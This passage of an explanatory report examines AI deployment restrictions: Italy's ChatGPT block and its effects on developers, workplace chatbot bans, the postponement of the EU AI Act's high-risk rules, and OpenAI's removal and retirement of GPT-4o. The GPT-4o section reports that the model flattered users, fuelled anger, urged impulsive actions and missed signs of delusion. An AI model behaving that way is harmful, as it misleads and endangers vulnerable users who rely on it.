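- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, instead of on a contract with the user
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for false information about them to be corrected or deleted
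- ask Italian users to confirm their age before they could use the service again.

A full system for verifying ages could wait until the end of September. OpenAI made changes and restored access on 28 April.

There was clear demand for access during those weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite Italian developers who complained online about losing a tool they used every day, and warnings that the block threatened the competitiveness of Italian businesses. These warnings reflect a fear of falling behind, since developers in France and Spain still had ChatGPT. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, also objected, calling the block disproportionate. But the Garante is independent of ministers, and it kept the block in place until OpenAI had met its immediate conditions. Public pressure may have encouraged the authority to move quickly or to allow more time for age verification, but the simplest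 explanation for ChatGPT's return is that OpenAI complied.

### What the block cost developers

The block also let economists measure what people lose when somebody takes a chatbot away. Two teams used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and log each change to it. They compared programmers in Italy with others in nearby countries, using a method called difference-in-differences:

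effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

If output falls by 5 percent in Italy and 4 percent in France as Easter approaches, the method attributes only the difference of one percentage point to the block. This is correct only if output in Italy and elsewhere would have moved in parallel without the block.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The figure covers only releases, the finished versions of software that developers offer for download, and only developers who listed a company or other organisation in their profiles. About 2.4 percent of these developers recorded a release on a typical day, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures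 of their activity did not change significantly, and the researchers found no effect on releases after the first two days.

Their 2024 paper supersedes that one and reaches a much milder conclusion. It compares the output of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output overall. Italian developers' daily likelihood of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 percent, but this drop was not significant by the usual standard once the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes (p = 0.083).

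Less experienced developers, meaning those with newer accounts, were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty answers from ChatGPT had been slowing these developers down, though they could not rule out that ChatGPT had merely distracted them.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge changes, fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the block. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT returned, developers in Italy did 9.6 percent more of the reviewing and discussion through which programmers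 share knowledge.

The two teams disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, and they argue that a few days are too short to capture work that goes through repeated rounds of coding and testing. That is plausible, but a longer period also leaves more time for unrelated events to make Italy differ from its neighbours.

Even the larger estimate is modest for the average developer. Italians in the sample made about six productive contributions a week, so a 6.4 percent fall means one fewer every two or three weeks. Regular ChatGPT users probably lost more, because the average includes developers who had never used it. Many also had a substitute in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and remained available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mention Google's Bard, but Google had opened it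 only to people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Others got around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris, and Italians began searching for VPNs immediately. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how many such searches Italians would have made without the block. On an index from 0 to 1, actual searches were 0.52 above that estimate on the first working day and 0.21 above it on average over the first week. They had no daily figures for VPN use, so they also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. The number of people in Italy using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but the number using its unlisted ones, which are harder to block, rose by about a tenth.

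These figures do not measure how many people reached ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers. But the figures suggest that some Italians got around the block while it was in force. A block that some people evade may be good enough for a privacy order, because it still puts pressure on the company to change its practices. If the worry were that a model could help somebody build a weapon, a few determined users might defeat the block's purpose.

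### Withholding a system and taking one away

The GPT-2 and Bing cases suggest that withholding a new system is easier than taking away one that people already use. OpenAI withheld a model the public had never had and completed its staged release after nine months. Microsoft restricted conversations that testers were already having and began loosening the limits after four days. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they have it, would predict this difference.

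The Google and Italian cases do not fit the idea that delays are easier to maintain before people have a system. Few outsiders had used the system Google was withholding, yet the company hurried to release a chatbot once a competitor had attracted the public. Italy blocked ChatGPT for people who already relied on it, and the block lasted until OpenAI met the conditions for lifting it. Who controlled the delay may have mattered more than whether people already had the system, since Microsoft and Google could lose customers and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had none.

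Four cases can suggest the contrast but cannot establish it. They differ in the year, the reason for the restriction, the money at stake and the alternatives open to users, and any of these could explain how long each restriction lasted. Bing allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because Microsoft was withholding the product from some people while restricting it for others. The waiting list lasted about twelve weeks, until Microsoft (2023) dropped it on 4 May, crediting "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". Microsoft first loosened the limit on existing testers' conversations much sooner, but only by one turn, and a limit was still in place when the waiting list ended.

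## Workplace bans, unapproved AI use and the campaign to delay the EU AI Act

Companies have more ways to press for access than parents or Bing's testers had. They buy AI in bulk, and their trade associations meet the officials who write AI rules. Even so, some large employers banned chatbots in 2023. In 2025, other large companies campaigned to postpone parts of the EU AI Act.

### Why firms adopt before they know that AI pays

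Managers often have to decide on a new technology before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations respond to such uncertainty by copying others in their field that seem successful or legitimate. A regional insurer that can't judge how useful a chatbot would be may get one because the biggest insurer has bought one.

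Firms also feel pressure to adopt AI because they fear falling behind rivals. In *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993), the management scholars Eric Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf describe firms that adopt an innovation because many others have, whatever they think of it. Suppose an insurer doubts that AI will cut its costs. If it buys AI along with its rivals and the projects fail, they all waste similar sums, but if it refuses and its rivals' projects succeed, its costs will be higher than theirs. An insurer that mainly wants to avoid ending up below average will buy AI even if it thinks failure is more likely.

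Managers also have their own careers to protect. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that managers may ignore their own doubts and copy other managers, because a shared mistake damages their reputations less than one made alone. A chief executive who alone decides against AI and turns out to be wrong can expect more blame than one who makes the same mistake as everyone else.

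A safety delay could weaken two of these motives. A legal ban would give cautious chief executives an excuse to wait, and firms that imitate others may wait if the firms they admire do.

A few early adopters can tip a whole industry. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) assumes that each person joins in once enough others have. Here is an invented industry of 100 firms:

| Firms | Adopt once this many others have | Total adopters |
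|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 |

All 100 firms end up using AI, though only five wanted it regardless of what others did. If only four had, no other firm would follow and adoption would stop at 4 percent.

A delay that stops the first five firms from adopting AI therefore stops the other 95 too. Once all 100 have adopted, taking AI away from those five has no effect on the rest, because the 95 remaining users are still enough to meet every firm's threshold. A staged release could trigger demand in the same way if the selected firms act as the enthusiasts, and European banks did ask for Claude Mythos Preview after its restricted release in 2026. The example leaves out firms that try AI and give it up.

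### Employers that banned chatbots in 2023

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February 2023. In May, Samsung banned chatbots on its devices and networks after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Apple introduced restrictions the same month. In Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study*, a survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries, 27 percent said their organisation had banned generative AI, at least temporarily. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks.

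Companies that banned chatbots at work mainly feared leaks. Text that an employee types into a public chatbot goes to another company's servers, and the developer might use it to train a model that later reveals it to someone else. A workplace ban is a deployment delay that a customer imposes only on its own staff.

Samsung told its staff from the start that the ban was temporary and that it was looking for a secure way to use the tools, according to a memo that Bloomberg reported. In November 2023 it presented its own model, Gauss, which employees were already using. By August 2024, CNBC reported, JPMorgan had given more than 60,000 employees a portal to OpenAI's models. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's head of data and analytics, said the bank had set up the portal so that its data would not train the model.

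Both companies therefore let their staff use AI again once they had a way to protect their data. OpenAI had helped by launching ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and promising not to train its models on business customers' data. Demand probably helped end the bans, since OpenAI built the product to win corporate customers, but it did so by getting the fault fixed. Data leaks are unusually easy to fix this way because a contract can settle what happens to a bank's data. No contract could remove a fault such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

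These companies are also famous, and their decisions made the news. A small law firm that still bans chatbots has no reason to announce it, so nobody knows how many of the 2023 bans are still in force.

### Staff who use AI without permission

Employees can get round a workplace ban on AI, much as some Italians got round the block on ChatGPT. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, is the largest survey on this, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as using a forbidden tool or putting confidential material into a public chatbot. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university's involvement makes the survey more credible than most in this field.

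*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a 2025 MIT study found employees using personal chatbot accounts for daily work at more than 90 percent of companies, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. These figures are shares of companies, not workers, and they come from a small sample of 52 interviews and survey answers from 153 business leaders.

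Lichtenberg mainly covers a 2026 survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software to help staff use other software. WalkMe profits when executives think adoption is going badly. In the survey, 62 percent of executives said people overstate the risk of unapproved AI use compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

This is weak evidence of a fear of missing out, because the executives gave an opinion and did not report what they had allowed. In the same survey, 78 percent of executives wanted to discipline staff for unapproved AI use.

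The workers' answers suggest more reluctance than demand. In the previous 30 days, 54 percent had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33 percent had not used AI at all. The article's headline describes 80 percent of workers as refusing outright to adopt AI, but WalkMe cautions that the non-users are not resisting. Some workers who break the rules may not know them, since 34 percent could not say which tools their employer had approved. The surveys make it likely that unapproved use is common, but none measured how many people would defy a clear ban.

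### The campaign to postpone the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans some practices and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its most detailed requirements cover high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring or credit scoring (listed in Annex III) and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices (Annex I). Companies that sell these systems must manage risks such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack.

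The EU AI Act lets companies release a system as soon as it complies, but meeting the requirements can delay a release. The companies campaigning for a delay wanted to postpone the requirements instead.

Businesses had opposed the Act before it became law. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned the European Parliament of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States (Fortune, 2023). The EU passed the law anyway, and it entered into force in August 2024.

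On 3 July 2025, executives from companies including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral sent another major letter, asking for a "two-year clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The letter had 46 signatories, who said industries should be able "to deploy AI at the scale required by global competition" (The Star, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*).

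Verdict (2025) reported that the EU AI Champions Initiative, which represents 110 companies, organised the letter, and that more than 30 start-up founders and investors criticised the Act in a separate letter. Some governments also wanted more time. The law firm Pinsent Masons described Polish government proposals that raised the possibility of a similar pause.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters at its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also ruled out a grace period and a pause, because the deadlines were law and the Commission had to enforce them. But he promised to take industry's concerns seriously and mentioned a package, planned for later that year, to simplify the rules. In September another official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an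 "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. As Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains, the rules would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, preferred fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees agreed, adopting their report by 101 votes to 9. The amendments became law in July 2026, and these are the dates as of December 2026:

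| Rules | Original start | Current start | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |

The executives had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems by less than two years and, as the law firm Steptoe confirms, did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models. Lawmakers also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

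For some products, the postponement could last much longer than 16 months. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Later dates therefore give companies more time to put exempt systems on the market. Companies that often update their software will lose the exemption sooner.

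### Why the Commission moved the dates

The lack of technical standards is the best-documented reason for delaying the EU AI Act. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate accuracy means.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard only in October 2026. Many EU countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

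MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the Commission had said in June 2025, before the executives' letter, that it was open to a pause if compliance tools were late. The letter therefore cannot have given the Commission the idea, although it may have made a postponement more likely.

What the EU postponed also fits this explanation. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, whose developers also lacked official standards but had a voluntary code of practice that the Commission offered as a practical alternative. If business pressure had been enough by itself, those developers might have won a delay too. However, their duties already applied by November 2025, and lawmakers may find it harder to suspend rules in force than to postpone future ones.

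Late standards justify some postponement, but not necessarily the one lawmakers chose. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have applied sooner if the standards were ready early. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates, which will apply even if every standard is ready by spring 2027. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for exactly those dates. This is weak evidence that it influenced lawmakers, because the dates were already the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal, and fixed dates make planning easier.

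Another complaint is the cost of compliance. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Loosening a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI would save about €223 million. These sums are small for an economy the size of the EU's, but the Commission acknowledged that some of its earlier estimates of the Act's costs might have been too low.

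Companies did say they feared falling behind. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes a submission in which Meta asked for a pause to allow reforms "without risking the EU falling behind in the global AI race". But a company that only wanted lower costs would also have good reason to talk about Europe's competitiveness, so such statements are weak evidence of companies' motives.

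The fear also differs from the one in the experiments with parents. The Act binds every company that sells high-risk AI in the EU, so a European manufacturer need not worry that a neighbouring company will ignore the rules, but it may still worry about a competitor in Texas that uses AI without those restrictions.

Pressure from the United States did not depend on European demand for AI. The Irish Times reported in *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) that, according to a senior EU official, the bloc had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. The newspaper also reported fears that Donald Trump might start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons to Ukraine. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much this pressure mattered. American developers would presumably have welcomed relief from the rules on general-purpose models, but they did not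 get it.

Most likely, late standards created a real problem, and pressure from business and Washington made the Commission more willing to solve it with a long postponement. It could have relied more on guidance or on lenient enforcement at first. The Act is therefore a partial example of demand defeating a safety measure, and fear of falling behind was only one source of that demand. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding, objects that the EU has only postponed the problem. If companies agree with her, they may campaign again before December 2027.

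### Slow adoption and whose demand officials hear

Most businesses are in less of a hurry than the letters suggest. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In the EU, Eurostat found that about a fifth of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reported that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed saw some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

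Some American policy analysts want the government to create more demand for AI. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that businesses will adopt AI too slowly without help. It suggests rewarding universities that train young people to introduce AI at local firms, and cites China's target of 90 percent adoption by 2030.

McKinsey's figure is consistent with many firms having adopted AI because others did, but also with AI taking several years to pay off as firms reorganise their work around it. Demand could also rise later even where adoption is low now. In the hypothetical industry above, adoption could go from 5 percent to 100 without the firms changing their opinion of AI. For now, though, a delay would keep AI from most American firms without taking away anything they already use. Their employees might object more. In a Gallup survey from the third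 quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily.

Officials heard mostly from organisations with a strong interest in the outcome. When the Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025, several business representatives wanted the high-risk rules to apply later, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for a delay. Smaller firms asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

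However, small companies did not all agree. The European Digital SME Alliance's joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* called for a new timetable because most standards were late. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, called the postponement urgent for the same reason.

Large companies can afford to lobby more often. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. This covers all digital laws, not just the AI Act. The Commission also skipped a full impact assessment of the amendments because it considered them technical, so officials had less independent evidence to weigh against companies' claims.

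The companies' opponents still won some concessions. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register a system in a public database if they judged that it was not high-risk after all. Campaign groups, doctors and the EU's data-protection authorities objected, and lawmakers kept a simplified registration requirement.

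## OpenAI's removal, restoration and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, individual subscribers, who have no trade association to lobby for them, got OpenAI to promise the return of GPT-4o about a day after the company removed it from ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, subscribers protested even more, but the company did not restore it. These two removals are easier to compare than the GPT-2 and Bing cases because they involved the same company and the same model.

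OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Began withdrawing a three-day-old update to GPT-4o | Excessive flattery, with possible risks to users |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A single, simpler system built on GPT-5 |
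| 8 to 12 August 2025 | Restored it for paying users | Users' feedback |
| September 2025 | Began switching sensitive conversations to other models | Safety |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Little remaining use and better replacements |

### The April update

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the fault partly to a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

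Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. These users were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

Users complained as soon as the update reached everyone, and OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw it. The company said the model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Safety was therefore part of the reason for the withdrawal, which met little resistance because the most vocal users wanted it. Users' preferences had worked against safety only days earlier, when OpenAI gave good test results more weight than testers' doubts.

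OpenAI went back to a version from March. Altman's comments suggest that this version was also too sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### The August removal and its reversal

OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It removed the model three days later but did not give these failures as the reason. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the new model as a single system that would adjust how much it reasoned to suit each question, so users would no longer have to choose from a list of models.

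OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as safer. In tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, and the company acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied. But it kept selling GPT-4o to software developers through its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. This suggests that OpenAI did not think the model was too dangerous to use.

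The removal was mainly a product decision, but it also made ChatGPT safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Bringing GPT-4o back therefore made ChatGPT less safe.

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the events as they happened. Users got no notice and lost GPT-4o as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Around noon in California on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. On 12 August he said that all paying users had it in their menus again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

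Some of the first complaints may have been about a separate fault on launch day. The component that chose between versions of GPT-5 broke for part of the day, and in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said this was why the new model had "seemed way dumber". OpenAI fixed the fault the next day.

OpenAI only partly reversed the August removal. GPT-5 remained the default, and people with free accounts, who made up most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, never got GPT-4o back. Ticong reported that some subscribers cancelled in protest, but free users had no subscription to cancel.

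### A safety measure that survived protest

In September 2025, OpenAI announced an explicit safety measure in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would soon switch some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who paid for GPT-4o might therefore not get it when they were most upset.

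Users noticed when testing began. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their strong reactions and explained that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. OpenAI kept the measure, and on 3 October, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it began sending these messages to a faster version of GPT-5 that it had trained to recognise distress.

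This restriction may have lasted because subscribers could still use GPT-4o for most of their messages and so had less reason to cancel. OpenAI also had stronger reasons to keep the restriction than it had for simplifying the model menu. In August, the company had been sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

### Retirement in February 2026

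So many people asked about GPT-4o at a public question session in late October that Altman remarked on it. He said the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for the time being. On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. OpenAI did not mention any danger from GPT-4o.

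According to anonymous people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Their account appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. OpenAI did not publicly give safety as a reason for the retirement.

After the retirement, business and university customers could still use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access through the API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving developers with an older version from November 2024. Protesters who wanted exactly the model they knew could no longer get it through the API.

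### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that about 13 percent expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o and 27 percent expressed attachment to it, while 6 percent expressed both. One user who relied on the model for creative work called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o it was no longer him.

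Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign. Reactance theory, an idea from psychology, predicts that people who feel somebody has taken away a freedom will try to win it back. Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about users' rights, such as consent or having a say:

| Language about losing a choice | Posts | Share that also used rights-based language |
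|---|---|---|
| None or indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

Complaints about rights were much more common when people described the change as imposed on them, but expressions of grief and betrayal were not. This fits the theory, but the result for coercive language depends on about 16 posts. Saying that a company forced a change is also close to making an argument about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint. Lai treats the link as an association, and the posts cannot show that keeping the old model in the menu would have prevented the campaign. It is still plausible that removing the model led to the campaign, because a company can add GPT-5 without taking anything from people who prefer GPT-4o.

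How much attachment researchers find depends on which posts they choose and how they classify them. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and classified 38 percent of the English posts and 78 percent of the Japanese posts as expressing attachment. Naito attributes the gap to culture, with Japanese users more likely to describe a relationship and English speakers more likely to joke or protest. The gap may also have arisen because the samples, about 75 posts in each language and mostly from one platform, captured different groups of fans.

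Wu's study is far larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using categories that Wu had defined. The most common themes among the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify were OpenAI's response and trustworthiness (15 percent) and experiences with the model (15 percent), followed by organising the campaign (11 percent). About 40 percent of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could give two:

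| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Users also made a demand in nearly half of the classifiable posts. In 46 percent of those posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted it to restore or keep GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to interference with the model's behaviour, including the switching of sensitive conversations to another model, and in a fifth they wanted more control over which model they used. So although the hashtag was about keeping GPT-4o, most of the posts with demands did not include one for access to it. OpenAI could have met some of the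 demands by explaining its decisions better and giving longer notice, without keeping the model.

These percentages are provisional. Wu checked the classification of reasons by having five AI models and one person sort the same 200 posts. The person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from moderate to good for the main categories. Wu had not yet run these checks on the themes or demands.

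### What hashtag samples leave out

People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to write #keep4o, so the samples describe how committed campaigners argued. They cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users cared about GPT-4o, or even what share of GPT-4o's regular users were attached to it.

The percentages are also based on posts instead of people. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten original posts each, so a few very active users could change the percentages considerably. And people who post in public may exaggerate their grief to get a company's attention.

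Lai found few stories of people moving to another service, and argues that users who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model could not take it elsewhere. Only 2 percent of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about alternatives. But people who had quietly switched to a rival would have had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so both studies would miss most of them.

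OpenAI has better data on ordinary users, but outsiders cannot check it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found signs of possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent of users. That would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, compared with the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study. OpenAI's figure covers attachment to ChatGPT as a whole, not only to GPT-4o.

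### Replika's return to existing users

Replika, an app for creating AI companions, faced a similar revolt in February 2023, when its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. In research that Lai reviews, users described the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. In March, Luka let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

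Luka's removal of the feature is closer to a safety restriction than the August removal of GPT-4o, since Naito classes it as a change to safety or content rules. Luka's compromise also fits the endowment effect, because it restored the feature only to people who had lost it. A developer could phase out a risky feature the same way, and the number of people with access would shrink as existing users left. However, the remaining users would still be exposed to the risk, and they might be the most dependent on the feature.

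OpenAI had reason to expect this kind of reaction. It had supplied Replika's underlying model in 2020, and its staff had read posts from distressed users after Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### Why the second removal held

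The size of the protest cannot explain why OpenAI gave way in August but not in February, because posting in Wu's sample peaked around the February retirement. Supporters also signed more than half a dozen petitions, one of which passed 21,000 signatures, according to Small (2026).

Longer notice probably helped a little. Users had 15 days to save conversations and try other models, compared with none in August. That was still short for people who had built their work around GPT-4o, and it was not the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice. In May 2026 OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice for another model, o3. Notice also gives opponents time to organise before a model is removed.

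OpenAI believed the replacements had improved too. In August, subscribers could choose only a new model that many found cold and that had malfunctioned on its first day. By February, they had GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Committed users were not persuaded, and one of their most common reasons for wanting GPT-4o was that it had no equivalent. Before *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured whether the newer models were colder.

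The fall in use is a stronger explanation. In August, OpenAI took GPT-4o away from everyone who used it by default. By January, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, so OpenAI could expect to lose few subscriptions by retiring it. That percentage understates demand, though. OpenAI had itself reduced the model's use by making GPT-5 the default and limiting GPT-4o to subscribers, who had to select it from a menu for each new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. To Vima puts the number of people still using it at possibly hundreds of thousands.

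Meanwhile, OpenAI's legal risk had grown. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Around the end of January a California judge combined 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the retirement the day before this ruling. The group brought over half of the cases, so it has an interest in taking credit, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the retirement. But the lawsuits did give OpenAI a reason to fear keeping the model as well as removing it, and accounts of its internal meetings suggest it took the potential for harm seriously.

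The fall in use probably made it practical for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, and the danger of further harm probably made doing so more urgent. Usage, the danger of harm, the replacement models and the notice period all changed over the same six months, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. A developer that wants a withdrawal to last could still learn from how OpenAI moved most people to another model before removing the old one completely.

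### Little sign of a race among users

Fear that other people would get ahead is not among the six main reasons in Wu's study, though a few posts of that kind could be among the 1.6 percent that gave another reason or among those about help with work. The August removal gave users little cause for this fear, because ChatGPT's customers all lost GPT-4o at roughly the same time. The creative professional whom Lai quotes lost a familiar way of working, but competitors who used ChatGPT lost the same model. GPT-5 was also more capable in most respects, so people who wanted an advantage over others had a reason to accept the change.

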